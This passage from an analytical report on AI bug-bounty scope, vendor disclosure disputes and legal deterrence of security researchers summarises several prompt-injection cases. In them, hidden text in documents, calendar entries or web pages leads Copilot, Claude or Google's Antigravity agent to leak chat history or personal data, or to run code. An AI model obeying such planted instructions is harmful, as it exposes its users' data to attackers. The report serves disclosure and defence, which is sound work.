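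Microsoft's handling of two sets of reports on Copilot in January 2026 fits this pattern. Researchers at the security firm Varonis had found that one click on a link could make the assistant reveal the victim's name, location and details from past chats. Microsoft fixed the flaw, as Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports. At about the same time, engineer John Russell disclosed four findings, including ways to make Copilot reveal its hidden instructions and to run commands inside its isolated workspace. HackingPassion's *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt data theft one click* quotes Microsoft's reply that these findings "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities". TecnetOne's *Copilot and prompt injection* presents the dispute as a disagreement over how to distinguish security flaws from limits of the technology.

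Both accounts of Russell's reports come from minor blogs, so the details may be unreliable. Microsoft probably treated the cases differently because the Varonis attack took data from a victim, whereas Russell had shown Copilot misbehaving for the person using it. If so, Microsoft was judging flaws by the harm they cause. Russell published his findings anyway, so Microsoft's refusal did not keep them private.

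Some vendors combine the two approaches. One policy in the sample accepts a flaw only when the model's output changes a victim's account or data. OpenAI's safety bounty, described in the first section, names prompt injection but also requires that it cause a harmful action or a leak. A researcher who reads such a policy knows what she has to demonstrate and is less likely to spend time on a flaw that the vendor will dismiss.

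### Silence is not refusal

Piao and colleagues sorted all 264 vendors into three groups by how they approach AI flaws.

Forty-six vendors (17%) were classed as proactive. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage AI reports and support them with definitions, examples or testing guides. Another 29 only add AI products or flaws to their lists. The remaining eight, which included OpenAI and GitHub at the time, direct AI problems to a separate form or address and don't pay for those reports.

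The largest group, at 115 vendors (44%), has a policy or a contact address but is silent on AI flaws. The third group, labeled "restrictive," has 103 vendors (39%). That label makes the industry look more hostile than it is, because 96 of these vendors simply have no reporting channel and only seven expressly refuse AI reports. One of the seven, the Brazilian bank Nubank, described its exclusion of applications based on language models as temporary.

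If a policy refuses a type of flaw, a researcher knows that a report will earn nothing, so she can stop there or publish. She has to guess whether the vendor would accept a report when the policy is silent about the flaw. Anyone who took Cursor's silence for a refusal would have kept a serious flaw from a vendor that had already patched a prompt injection, as the first section described.

In the first section's invented example, the reward is $2,000 and the other terms come to −$400, so reporting is worthwhile only if the researcher thinks her report has more than a 20% chance of being accepted. Someone who has read Cursor's published security notices might put that chance at 50%, while a newcomer who has seen only the policy might guess 10%. The vendor then hears from people who already know its habits but not from newcomers who may have found the same flaw.

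Bounty platforms reduce the uncertainty a little. Of the 115 silent vendors, 49 host their programs on platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, whose report forms now include categories for AI flaws. A researcher can select "prompt injection" even though the vendor has never mentioned it. But the platform provides these categories, so they are not evidence that the vendor will accept the report.

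### Current scope lists

The table shows how much the wording of scope lists differs. The entries for Glean, Priceline, Brave, Nubank and Cursor come from Piao and colleagues, whose data run to August 2025. The general Google entry comes from the table that Google (2023) published when it first explained which AI reports it would reward. Google has since created a separate reward table for AI products.

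| Vendor | Date | Accepts | Excludes or sends elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations |
| OpenAI, safety bounty | 2026 | Prompt injections that hijack a victim's agent at least half the time | Jailbreaks |
| Google, AI products in general | October 2023 | Anything that meets its usual tests for a security or abuse problem | Harm already possible with other tools; known issues; copyright |
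| Google Antigravity, a code editor | November 2025 | Not listed here | Data leaks and code execution by prompt injection through the browser agent |
| Glean, workplace search | August 2025 | Data theft and insecure handling of output in language models | Not listed here |
| Priceline, travel booking | August 2025 | AI flaws that someone can exploit "in a meaningful way", case by case | Not listed here |
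| Brave, web browser | August 2025 | Not listed here | "AI misuse" and problems with models |
| Nubank, banking | August 2025 | Not listed here | All applications based on language models, temporarily |
| Cursor, code editor | August 2025 | No mention of AI flaws | No mention of AI flaws |

Google's two entries show why researchers need to read more than the general rules. A prompt injection that steals a programmer's files would seem to meet the usual tests for a security problem, but Google's list for that product excludes it from rewards.

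### Testing the vendors' reasons

Many of the policies explain their exclusions. Piao and colleagues found that eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven called the behavior expected, five said it could not be reproduced, four considered the risk low and two said there was nothing they could patch.

"Expected behavior" can mean that the vendor designed the product to act that way, or that its engineers know models tend to act that way. Only the first is a good reason to reject a report. In May 2026 the security firm RedAccess said that apps built with several AI coding tools were exposing sensitive data. The head of Replit, one of the toolmakers, answered that users choose whether an app is public and that public apps are supposed to be reachable, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026). Replit was right about any app whose owner made it public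 on purpose, but an owner who misunderstood the setting would not have expected the exposure.

Skyscanner, the travel search company, calls some problems acceptable behavior for a language model, using "expected behavior" to mean what engineers predict a model will do. Engineers do expect a model to follow stray instructions occasionally, but a user doesn't expect it to forward her mail as a result, and her expectation seems the better test.

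The argument that jailbreaks have too little impact to accept as flaws is strongest for those in a chat window. Google points out that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and its 2023 rules exclude harmful answers that anyone can already find online. The argument is weaker when the answer helps the user hurt other people, which is why OpenAI and Anthropic hold contests for jailbreaks in biology. It is also weaker when the model is an agent with access to other people's files. Requiring proof of harm can also create a problem for a researcher, since the rules forbid her to touch anyone else's data. She can usually solve it by opening two accounts and attacking one from the other, if the policy allows it.

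Reproducibility is a reasonable thing to ask about, but models do not behave the same way every time, and an attack that often fails can still be dangerous. If it works with probability s on each attempt, the chance that it works at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − s)^n

A prompt injection sent by email that succeeds one time in five has an 89% chance of working at least once on ten recipients. A vendor that requires a flaw to work every time would reject a report of it, and so would a vendor that uses OpenAI's threshold of 50%. Tenable's published advisory *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, rated medium, describes a flaw that did not work on every attempt. It might be fairer to ask researchers for the number of successes in, say, 20 tries and base the reward on the success rate.

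If a vendor changes its model before anyone triages a report, a valid finding can look false. Microsoft writes that it could no longer reproduce several behaviors people had reported in Copilot after it added and updated its defenses. Those reports may have been accurate when written, so a policy would do well to let researchers submit dated recordings.

A company can sometimes block an attack by changing other parts of a product, even when it cannot fix the model. OpenAI argued that problems with models are unsuited to bounties because they "cannot be fixed directly", and nobody yet knows how to make a model immune to hidden instructions. But Willison (2026) described an attack that Anthropic stopped without fixing the model. A website led Claude from link to link and so extracted the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic stopped the browsing tool from following links it found on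 fetched pages. Claude may be as easy to deceive as before, but attackers can no longer extract data by that route. The researchers received no bounty because Anthropic said it had already found the problem.

The excuse is therefore reasonable for flaws that affect only the text a model produces, but not for most flaws that leak data or run code, because vendors can block the last step of such an attack even if they can't prevent the first.

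GitHub gives a more candid reason. It accepts a low risk to keep the product usable, a kind of trade-off every software company makes. A researcher can at least see what GitHub has decided, though she may disagree about how low the risk is.

### Reports that turned on a definition

In October 2025 Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, found that hidden text in a document could make Claude send a user's earlier conversation to an attacker's account. He reported it to Anthropic through HackerOne on October 25. He writes in his post *Claude Pirate* that an hour later he received a reply saying the issue was explicitly out of scope because it concerned model safety.

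Rehberger thought this was a category mistake because, in his view, safety protects people from accidents and security protects them from adversaries, and his attack needed an adversary. He published an account of the attack but left out the exact text that triggers it. On October 30 Anthropic told him that data leaks of this kind were in scope after all and that it should not have closed the report. SecurityWeek reports the same order of events.

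Anthropic described the mistake as a process error, and it may have been only that, but the policy made it easy to make. A triager could file the same attack under model safety, because it works by misleading a model, or under security, because it sends private data to a stranger. The correction took five days and a public blog post, and a less experienced researcher might have accepted the first answer.

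In February 2026 LayerX, a browser security company, showed that instructions in a calendar entry could lead Claude to run code on a user's computer if the user had installed certain desktop extensions. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* rates the flaw ten out of ten on the usual severity scale. Anthropic declined to fix it, and did not reverse that decision, because the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", meaning the set of attacks the company undertakes to defend the product against.

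An Anthropic spokesperson told Infosecurity Magazine, in *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, that the victim must have deliberately installed the tools and given them permission to run without asking. The company advised users to be as careful with these tools as with any other third-party software. Roy Paz of LayerX replied in the same article that AI tools are useful only if people give them deep access to their data, and that vendors then decline responsibility when the data is at risk.

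Anthropic has a point about the conditions. LayerX chose the maximum rating itself, and a flaw that requires a particular combination of extensions endangers fewer people than one in the basic product. But a user who lets Claude run commands has not given that permission to everyone who can put an entry in the user's calendar. The user in LayerX's test had only asked Claude to look at recent events and "take care of it". A threat model that treats consent to a tool as consent to every instruction that reaches it would exclude many of the risks of agents. When LayerX published its findings, it advised against using such connectors on machines where security matters and did not mention any change to the product.

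The most damaging misunderstanding involved Lovable, a Swedish company whose users build apps by describing them to an AI. Lovable had blocked access to the chats behind public projects, then accidentally restored it in February 2026 while reorganizing its permissions. Researchers reported the problem through HackerOne, whose staff closed the reports because they thought the chats were meant to be visible. This account is Lovable's own, as reproduced in CommunityOne's *Lovable Clarifies Public Project Chat Visibility*.

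The researcher who made the case public gives a different account. In The Stack's *Lovable spews user data, says chats were meant to be publicly accessible*, the researcher says that the first report went in on March 3 and that Lovable marked it as triaged, then protected new projects but left the old ones open. In Sifted's *Lovable denies mass data breach* (2026), the same person says the company marked the report as a duplicate. There seem to have been several reports, which may explain why the accounts don't match.

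After 48 days the researcher posted the flaw on X, and the post had more than half a million views by the next evening. Lovable (2026) responded that it had suffered no data breach and that the visibility of code in public projects was "intentional behavior", though it admitted that its explanation of "public" had been unclear. Later that day, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*, it conceded that blaming the documentation was not enough. The exposed code included database passwords, which gave the researcher access to the records of real people at a Danish nonprofit. Within the week Lovable's chief executive, Anton Osika, apologized, wrote that the company's disclosure process "was broken", and said HackerOne was not to blame.

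Osika also said that the team had shipped a fix within hours of learning about the problem from X, so nearly all of the delay came from people who believed there was nothing to fix. *Lovable AI coding platform exposed user data 48 days*, an article on the small site I Am Not The Product, attributes that belief to outdated internal documents that described the exposure as expected. If this is right, better wording in the public policy would not have helped, because the triagers were relying on documents that researchers could not see.

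Lovable had disputed a vulnerability on similar grounds before. A 2025 entry in the public catalogue says strangers could read or alter the databases of apps made with Lovable. *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, records the company's objection that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data.

Google seemed to hold two opinions of the same flaws in its code editor, Antigravity. In August 2025 Rehberger had published a series of 29 posts about AI agents and coding tools. According to Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), vendors had fixed many of the flaws, and he published others to hold unresponsive vendors to account. The list in Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* includes flaws in Claude Code and GitHub Copilot that received catalogue numbers. It also includes four posts about Windsurf, a code editor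 whose maker he had warned in May.

After that warning, Google paid about $2.4 billion for a license to Windsurf's code, and in November it released Antigravity, which is based on that code. Rehberger checked for the old flaws and found them still there. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes five flaws, including ones that let attackers steal data and run commands. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* demonstrates another data theft, using hidden text on a web page, and notes that Google's approach was to warn users of the risk.

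According to Willison, Google told one researcher that such a flaw was "intended behavior". Yet on its page for bug hunters, Google listed data leaks and code execution through the browser agent as known issues that it was working to fix and would not pay for. The second description is more honest, because a company does not usually work to fix behavior it intends. Google appears to have started publishing it only after reports had arrived, so in this case the reports did change the text.

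A list of known issues saves researchers from reporting flaws the vendor already knows about, but it also gives them less reason to report new variants of those flaws. Someone who finds one can expect no payment for a report and some attention for a blog post. 0DIN's *Faking the pipeline*, a later account of another data leak in Antigravity, calls this kind of attack "established ground" for coding agents. A list like Google's would do less harm if it had an expiry date, after which the flaws became eligible for payment again.

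In all of these disputes, the researcher reported the flaw, disagreed with the answer, and published. Most refusals need not end this way. Rehberger has an audience and LayerX sells security products, so both gain from publication. A student who gets the same reply may never mention it, and her case would not appear in any blog or newspaper. The known cases can therefore show that a definition delayed a repair or was later reversed, but not how many reports such definitions prevent.

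### The case for a narrow scope

Vendors have good reason to worry about the number of reports, because somebody has to read each one. Jeremy Stanley, who handles vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, wrote in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that the projects' processes were "bursting at the seams" under the current volume of reports. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public tally of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. By November 2, 2026, it had disclosed 5,087 of them to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Some of the others may have fixes that Anthropic hasn't heard of, and some were probably recent, but repair is clearly much slower than discovery.

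These are ordinary software flaws that AI helped to find, and most of the projects have fewer paid staff than an AI company, but the pressure on triage is similar. Maintainers could once relieve it by throwing away most AI-written reports, because so many were nonsense. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the Linux kernel, said the reports had suddenly become good, in remarks quoted by Willison (2026) in April. Maintainers now have to choose among real flaws, and a scope clause is one way to make that choice in advance.

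Reviewing jailbreak reports can take a lot of engineering time for each improvement that results. To use invented numbers, if a vendor accepted jailbreaks and received 400 reports a month, and an engineer spent half an hour on each, the reports would take 200 hours a month. If one report in a hundred led to a better safeguard, the engineer would spend 50 hours reading for each improvement before anyone started work on it. In those 50 hours, the same engineer might find two flaws that let attackers steal data.

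Payment makes matters worse if the flaw has endless variants. Blocking one wording of a jailbreak leaves thousands of others, and a researcher could submit each one for a separate bounty. The vendor also cannot tell the researcher when the problem will be fixed, because retraining a model may remove the weakness, move it or have no effect. A contest with a fixed prize for a universal jailbreak avoids both problems, since the vendor pays once and learns about a weakness worth retraining for.

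Piao and colleagues compare AI vendors with the makers of spell-checkers, whom nobody blames for correcting the grammar of a hateful letter. In this view, AI is unusual in how much harm people now expect a vendor to prevent. The comparison is imperfect, because spell-checkers don't write the letter. Piao and colleagues also observe that AI companies are selling products they admit they can never fully fix, and compare this to the software industry's old habit of releasing a product first and getting it right by the third version.

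They recommend only that vendors track harmful output and misinformation through a dedicated channel and let outside researchers study the data, not that vendors put these problems in scope. This costs the vendor less than a bounty and suits flaws that have no single fix. Fifty reports that a homework helper gives lower marks to students with certain names may each be too slight to earn a reward, but the vendor could learn from them together what to test before releasing the next model. A researcher still has little reason to send the first report unless the form is short and someone replies.

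## How fear of legal action deters testing and reporting

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful or useful activity because they fear punishment. For example, a researcher who means no harm might stop testing because someone could mistake her for a password thief. Deterring an actual thief is not a chilling effect, since the law exists to stop him. The definition includes useful activity as well as lawful activity because researchers often cannot tell whether the law allows a particular test.

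Suppose a researcher suspects that an airline's chatbot will give out other passengers' bookings. Fear of legal action might lead her to avoid testing the chatbot at all, to start testing but abandon the project after reading the airline's terms of service, or to withhold the finding after confirming the flaw. She might also report it anonymously from a throwaway email address.

Anonymous reporting does the least damage because the airline still learns about the flaw. But its engineers may have no way to ask her questions, and she gives up public credit and probably any bounty. In the formula V = pR + B − c − qL, she lowers the legal risk q but also lowers R and B.

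Fear of legal action can stop researchers from reporting a flaw even after testing has gone smoothly. EFF's *Coders' Rights Project*, a set of guides from a digital rights group, explains that by reporting a flaw, a researcher who has accidentally broken a law also reveals what she did to find it. The Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, interviewed 20 researchers and looked at known cases of companies treating researchers badly. Gizmodo quotes its conclusion that disclosure was "a common thread uniting nearly every documented example". This pattern is partly inevitable, because companies don't often notice tests that nobody tells them about. Some of the 20 researchers used intermediaries or kept their findings from the public, according to Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities*.

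### Measuring work that nobody did

A researcher who avoids a product leaves no record of her decision. Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues (2017) point out in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* that even she may not know how much the law influenced her. She may also have been short of time or thought the product too obscure to be worth the effort.

One way to study deterrence is to track a large group of people before and after a law changes and compare them with a group the law doesn't reach. NUS Computing's *The Chilling Effect of Anti-Hacking Laws* (2026) describes such a comparison by Qiuhong Wang, Ruibin Geng and Seung Hyun Kim. In February 2009, one country amended its law to target programs for breaking into computers. The team collected every post from May 2007 to March 2011 on two hacking forums in that country and an English-language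 forum outside it, then used machine learning to identify the posts about security.

Before the amendment, security discussion followed similar trends on all three forums. Afterwards it declined 27% to 34% more steeply on the two affected forums than on the third. The estimated effect on each user was much smaller, because most users seldom posted about security. Among those who had posted about it before the amendment, the drop was about 1%, or nearly 2% after accounting for people's tendency to stick to their habits. Newcomers and occasional posters cut back the most, while veterans changed little.

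Users' fear may not explain all of the decline, because the affected forums also tightened their rules and removed old material, which could have reduced discussion by itself. The effect of a criminal law on forum posts may also differ from the effect of a company's policy on vulnerability reports. The difference between newcomers and veterans is probably the most useful result for vendors. If it also holds for people who report flaws, a vendor that asks only its regular contributors whether they worry about the law will underestimate how much the law deters newcomers.

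### Asking 75 companies for permission

Researchers can reduce their legal risk by asking a company's permission before testing its system. Few seem to do so, perhaps because a refusal would leave them worse off than not asking. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues wanted to find out how companies would answer such requests.

They chose 75 makers of consumer electronics and software and picked one product from each, such as a printer, a tablet or a smart toy. Four established researchers then asked for permission to test the products, writing from their own email accounts. Two were well-known professors at different universities, and the others worked independently, one in the United States and one in the European Union. Three other people had agreed to take part but withdrew, two of them because they feared companies would retaliate.

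If a company didn't reply, the researcher sent a registered letter to its legal department, though the independent American researcher chose not to send letters. In all, 36 companies replied. Fifteen gave permission, five refused, and ten seemed interested but never gave a clear answer. The team ended the other six exchanges, mostly because the company wanted a phone call, which the experiment didn't allow.

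Gamero-Garrido and colleagues excluded those six from the analysis, along with 16 companies that did not reply and might never have seen the request. Among the remaining 53, the academics got permission from 13 of 33 companies (39%) and the independent researchers from 2 of 20 (10%). A gap at least this large would be unlikely if affiliation made no difference (p = 0.028).

The gap remains when the excluded companies are counted. Across all 75 companies, the academics got permission from 13 of 38 and the independents from 2 of 37. But 14 of the American independent's 17 companies never replied and were excluded from the analysis, so at least 17 of the 20 independent cases that remained belong to the European. The statistical test therefore comes close to comparing two famous professors with one other person. A different independent researcher, or a less famous professor, might have had quite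 different results.

The team also varied one sentence of the request, mentioning the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in about half the emails. This US law restricts getting around digital locks, including those that protect software. Mentioning it made no statistically significant difference. The published counts for this comparison contradict each other, so it is unclear which version did better.

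Thirteen of the 15 companies attached conditions to their permission. Twelve wanted to hear about the findings in advance, and one of these asked for written notice of any vulnerability at least 60 days before publication. Four companies wanted editorial control over what the researcher published, and two required a non-disclosure agreement. A researcher who accepts editorial control becomes less likely to face a lawsuit but may never be able to publish, which could leave an academic worse off overall.

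Eighteen of the 53 companies had a published disclosure policy or bounty program. They granted permission more often than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. It may also reflect who wrote to them, since 15 of the 18 heard from the academics, who got permission more often. So the experiment doesn't show that having a policy makes a company more likely to grant permission.

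Without a published policy that permits testing, a researcher who wants permission has to ask the company and may not get a reply. More than half of the 75 companies contacted never answered, and one approval took eight months. One company replied that its bounty and disclosure policy already covered the proposed tests. A published permission like this applies equally to an unknown student and a professor, and neither has to write to the company and wait for an answer.

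### What 110 researchers said about their own decisions

For the second part of the study, Gamero-Garrido and colleagues surveyed people who had posted about vulnerabilities on public mailing lists. Participants rated how much they agreed with five statements about why they had chosen not to study a target. One statement concerned legal challenges. The other four concerned unpopular products, a lack of data, a lack of computing power and work that would take too long, and were included to keep participants from guessing the team's main interest.

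The distractors also provided a baseline. Some people agree with almost anything in a survey, so high agreement with the legal statement would mean little if agreement with the other four were just as high.

Over 38% of the participants agreed or strongly agreed that legal concerns had kept them from studying a target. They were 1.5 times as likely to strongly agree with this statement as with the average distractor (p = 0.034), and 14% strongly agreed with it but with none of the other four statements. However, 40 of the 110 participants strongly disagreed with it, slightly more than the average of 35.5 for the distractors. Legal risk seems to have mattered a great deal to some researchers and hardly at all to others.

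The team then asked about fear and threats directly. About 49% had feared legal action over their research, 22% had received a threat, and two people had been defendants in court. Among those who had feared legal action, 53% said the fear had stopped or changed a project. That is roughly a quarter of the whole sample, well below the 38% who had avoided a target. Yet a quarter of those who said they had never feared legal action also agreed that legal concerns had made them avoid a target. Perhaps they avoided it early enough that they never felt afraid. The measured size of the effect therefore depends on how the question is worded.

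In their written answers, participants described how fear of legal action had affected both their testing and their reporting. Some avoided companies known for threatening researchers, and more than 15 had dropped work on a target. One had destroyed the notes from a project, and another "sat on a vuln for a decade". Others still published, but anonymously or through a journalist.

The team invited 1,369 people and analyzed answers from only 110, or 8%. If none of the others had ever received a legal threat, the share who had would be 24 in 1,369, less than 2%. That assumption is extreme, especially because the invitation mentioned only "challenges" and did not single out people with legal troubles. The survey may also underestimate the effect of legal fear, since anyone who had left the field because of it had probably stopped posting to the mailing lists. The survey is good evidence that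 legal fear changes some researchers' choices, but weak evidence of how many.

The results are also nearly ten years old. In *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, Xiao and Sellars (2025) judge that the long-standing legal risks are now better understood and in some respects considerably lower. The US government has created a temporary exemption from the DMCA for good-faith security research. The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, in *Van Buren* (2021).

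### Contracts and stockpiled flaws

Researchers still describe serious legal risks despite these changes. For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers with experience of legal risk in the US or the UK, along with eight professionals, including lawyers, who had together supported thousands of researchers. The 36 researchers discussed 130 projects and incidents from more than three decades.

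In *Research on legal risk experiences*, Park sought volunteers who had thought seriously about legal risks, "even if nothing more came of it". This brought in people with good experiences as well as bad ones, but researchers who had never worried about the law had no reason to apply. The interviews can therefore show how legal risk changes decisions, but not how often it does.

*The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) reports that participating researchers named contract law as a risk most often. They mainly meant usage terms, which may restrict both studying a product and reporting the results. The next most common answers were the CFAA, the DMCA, defamation, the UK's Computer Misuse Act and fraud, in that order. Defamation becomes a risk when a company says that a published finding is false and damages its reputation. Researchers can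 be accused of fraud if they open accounts under invented names, for example to see whether a platform shows different advertisements to different people.

Contract law's prominence matters because vendors write their own usage terms. A company cannot change the CFAA, but it can delete the clause that forbids testing or promise not to enforce it against researchers. Contract disputes are also easier to start than criminal cases because the company needs no prosecutor. Pisaniello and colleagues found that a threat can be costly and disruptive for a researcher even when its legal basis is doubtful and the company never acts on it. One participant, threatened over research done in graduate school, was too frightened to eat and lost weight. The loss L in the formula therefore includes more than damages and fines.

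Some participants had abandoned projects or avoided whole areas of research. Others had continued, often because they felt a duty to report flaws that could harm the public. Another group had found vulnerabilities but kept them secret for fear of the legal consequences of reporting them, a practice Park and Thomas call stockpiling.

Stockpiling can be worse for users than if the researcher had never looked. The flaw stays open because the vendor doesn't know about it, and the researcher's notes are now worth stealing or buying. *Above the Parapets*, a summary of the study by disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for researchers, says that three participants had received offers of "life-changing money" for their stockpiles and their silence. One told the interviewers about thinking seriously about what the money could do for their family before refusing to sell.

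A stockpiled flaw may also stay secret for less time than it used to. As AI tools find vulnerabilities faster, an attacker is more likely to discover the same flaw independently, so someone who keeps a flaw quiet for years has less reason than before to believe that nobody else will find it.

Park and Thomas's interview participants had more bad experiences with institutional lawyers than good ones, and those who had worked in both universities and industry generally felt better protected in industry. These accounts complicate the view of Gamero-Garrido and colleagues, who suspected that university researchers have less to fear because their institution's lawyers will defend them. A professor may get permission for a test more easily but still have little help when facing a legal threat.

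Some researchers also doubted that recent improvements would last, because many depend on informal decisions or nonbinding guidance. Researchers may similarly doubt a vendor's promise not to sue if the vendor can withdraw it at any time. Pisaniello and colleagues nevertheless suggest that companies consider a voluntary pledge not to threaten good-faith researchers.

### What people do after a threat

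In *Under Pressure*, Doe and Whittaker (2026) studied how people respond after receiving a threat. Their pilot survey drew 90 security researchers and 22 journalists between December 2025 and January 2026. It was promoted in a security newsletter, on social media and on DataBreaches.net, a news site run by the journalist who uses the pseudonym "Dissent Doe".

About half of the respondents, including 52% of the researchers, had received at least one legal threat. Across the whole sample, 69% reported a threat against themselves or their employer. Of the people who had received legal threats, 73% consulted a lawyer and 63% did not retract or change their work. Some of those who retracted did so because their employer decided to, and others had no lawyer or employer to support them.

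The sample was not random, and people who had been threatened had an obvious reason to answer a survey about threats. Doe and Whittaker acknowledge this, though they were surprised that 23% had never received a threat of any kind. The difference between their 52% and the 22% in the 2017 survey does not show that threats have more than doubled, because the two teams recruited in different ways and Doe and Whittaker's sample included people who investigate criminal gangs and data leaks as well as those who look for software flaws.

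The 63% describes people who had already begun or finished some work and then had to decide whether to stand by it, so it leaves out work that fear prevented from the start. A separate question gives some idea of that. Forty-four percent said that fear of threats had affected their research or reporting, including some who had never received a threat. This figure is hard to apply to disclosure policies because it combines fear of lawsuits with fear of violent criminals. One researcher who had received legal demands and a subpoena still submitted findings, but no longer under their own name.

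Few of these disputes become public. By July 2026, the disclose.io archive *Research Threats* listed 75 confirmed incidents, yet about 70 researchers in the two surveys alone said they had received at least one legal threat. Some of those cases may be in the archive, and some of the threats may not have concerned a vulnerability, but the archive probably contains only a small share of all such disputes.

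A threat that becomes public can deter researchers who weren't involved in the dispute. In May 2026, a researcher using the name Nightmare Eclipse published several unpatched Windows vulnerabilities with working attack code. Microsoft said the researcher had not followed its disclosure process, and critics accused the company of threatening a criminal investigation. Microsoft had reason to object, since attackers could use the code before users had a fix. But other researchers who read about the case may conclude that a company can also use its disclosure policy as grounds for accusing them.

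### Why bounty hunters seem less worried

The bounty hunters in Akgul and colleagues' survey ranked legal threats near the bottom of their challenges. This seems to conflict with the other studies, which suggest that legal fear changes many decisions. Survivor bias in the survey explains part of the difference.

Another reason is probably that most of these hunters already work under a promise that reduces their legal risk. They still rated a legal safe harbor as the fourth most important of ten benefits of bug hunting, ahead of flexible hours and career opportunities.

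Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lawsuit would cost any researcher $20,000. A researcher in a bounty program might put the chance of being sued at 0.1%, for an expected loss of $20. Someone testing a product whose maker has published no rules might put the chance at 3%, for an expected loss of $600. A lawsuit would be equally bad for both, but only the second researcher would be likely to name the risk of one as a main problem.

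Recruitment also favored people whose reports had ended well. Most of the hunters who rated the challenges had probably published a bug report through HackerOne or Bugcrowd, so at least one company had let them make a finding public. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues recruited from open mailing lists, where nobody needed a vendor's approval to post.

The two surveys also used different questions. A researcher who avoided one product years ago because of legal concerns can truthfully say that such concerns once stopped her, but she may rate slow replies and low payments as greater difficulties in bug hunting today.

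Long experience is a less convincing explanation for why the hunters ranked legal threats so low. Of the 155 who said how long they had worked on bounties, 90 had done so for two years or less, and newcomers pulled back most in the forum study. The low ranking suggests that the programs' promises had calmed these newcomers, or that the more nervous ones had never joined. The survey does not show which explanation is right, but neither would justify a vendor in removing its safe harbor because hunters no longer complain about lawsuits.

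### How the risk differs for AI systems

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues asked mostly about products that a researcher could buy and take apart at home. Most leading AI models run on the vendor's computers, and researchers use them through an account. For these models, copyright law on digital locks probably matters less, while usage terms and computer access laws matter more.

*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) warned that a paying user of a hosted model might violate the CFAA by testing it in ways its terms of service forbid. The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA a year later in *Van Buren*, so that risk is probably smaller now. But a researcher who breaches the terms can still face a contract claim or lose the account she needs for her work.

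It is also harder to report flaws in hosted AI systems anonymously. A researcher who reports a printer flaw from a throwaway email address has usually left the manufacturer no record of her tests. If she reports a prompt injection in a hosted assistant, the vendor may be able to search its logs for the same text and find her account. When the vendor can do this, reporting anonymously lowers q by much less, and a frightened researcher may say nothing.

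Many people who find AI flaws also lack the protection that bounty hunters have. A vendor's promise not to sue may cover only work within its scope, and few vendors accept reports of bias or false statements. In January 2026, HackerOne introduced a framework meant to give legal clarity to outside AI researchers, including those who study safety and other unexpected behavior (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). The framework is voluntary, so it will help only where vendors adopt it.

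A teacher who notices that an AI homework helper gives lower marks to pupils with certain names may have no lawyer, no university to support her and no experience of dealing with vendors. If she tested her suspicion by opening accounts under invented pupils' names, she may also have broken the terms of service. She might well keep the finding to herself, even if the vendor would never have considered suing her.

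## What a safe harbor promises and what it leaves uncovered

In a safe harbor clause, a vendor promises not to sue researchers. In August 2018, Bugcrowd and Amit Elazari, then a doctoral candidate in law at Berkeley, launched disclose.io to give vendors a standard version to copy into their policies (Bugcrowd, 2018). The five main parts of this model clause deal with different legal risks.

### The parts of a model clause

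Suppose the researcher from the previous section tests whether the airline's chatbot will reveal other passengers' bookings. She opens two accounts, makes a booking with one, and uses the other to try to get the chatbot to reveal it. The airline's policy contains the model clause.

The airline first declares her research authorized under anti-hacking laws. The main one in the US, the CFAA, penalizes people who obtain information by accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding their authorized access. The owner's permission is therefore central to whether the research is an offense. *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) advises anyone testing someone else's system to get the owner's permission and keep a written copy. A published clause can serve as that permission, though a careful researcher would save a dated copy in case the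 page changes.

The airline also declares the research authorized under laws against circumvention and promises not to bring a claim over it. The DMCA's ban on bypassing digital locks applies even if the researcher never infringes a copyright. The 2021 exemption for good-faith security research covers devices the researcher has lawfully acquired. It covers other people's computers only if the owner or operator authorizes the work, so the airline's permission also helps a researcher qualify for the exemption. This part of the clause matters less for someone who only types prompts into a chatbot, because the US Copyright Office has clarified that prompt injection, jailbreaking and getting around rate limits do not violate the DMCA's ban.

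Next, the airline waives any usage terms that would interfere with the research. Without a waiver, its ordinary terms might prohibit tests that the disclosure policy invites, for example by forbidding second accounts or automated queries. The model policy takes priority over any terms that conflict with it. The waiver addresses contract law, the risk that participants in Park and Thomas's interviews named most often. Park and Albert note that people who have created an account find it harder to argue that the terms do not bind them, and most researchers who test hosted AI products need an account.

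If the chatbot shows the researcher a stranger's itinerary during testing, the model policy requires her to stop and report it at once. The airline promises not to "initiate or support" legal action over accidental violations made in good faith. The word "support" rules out helping someone else's lawsuit, for example by volunteering evidence. A shorter version of the clause adds a promise not to report such mistakes to the police. Neither version protects a researcher who knowingly breaks the rules.

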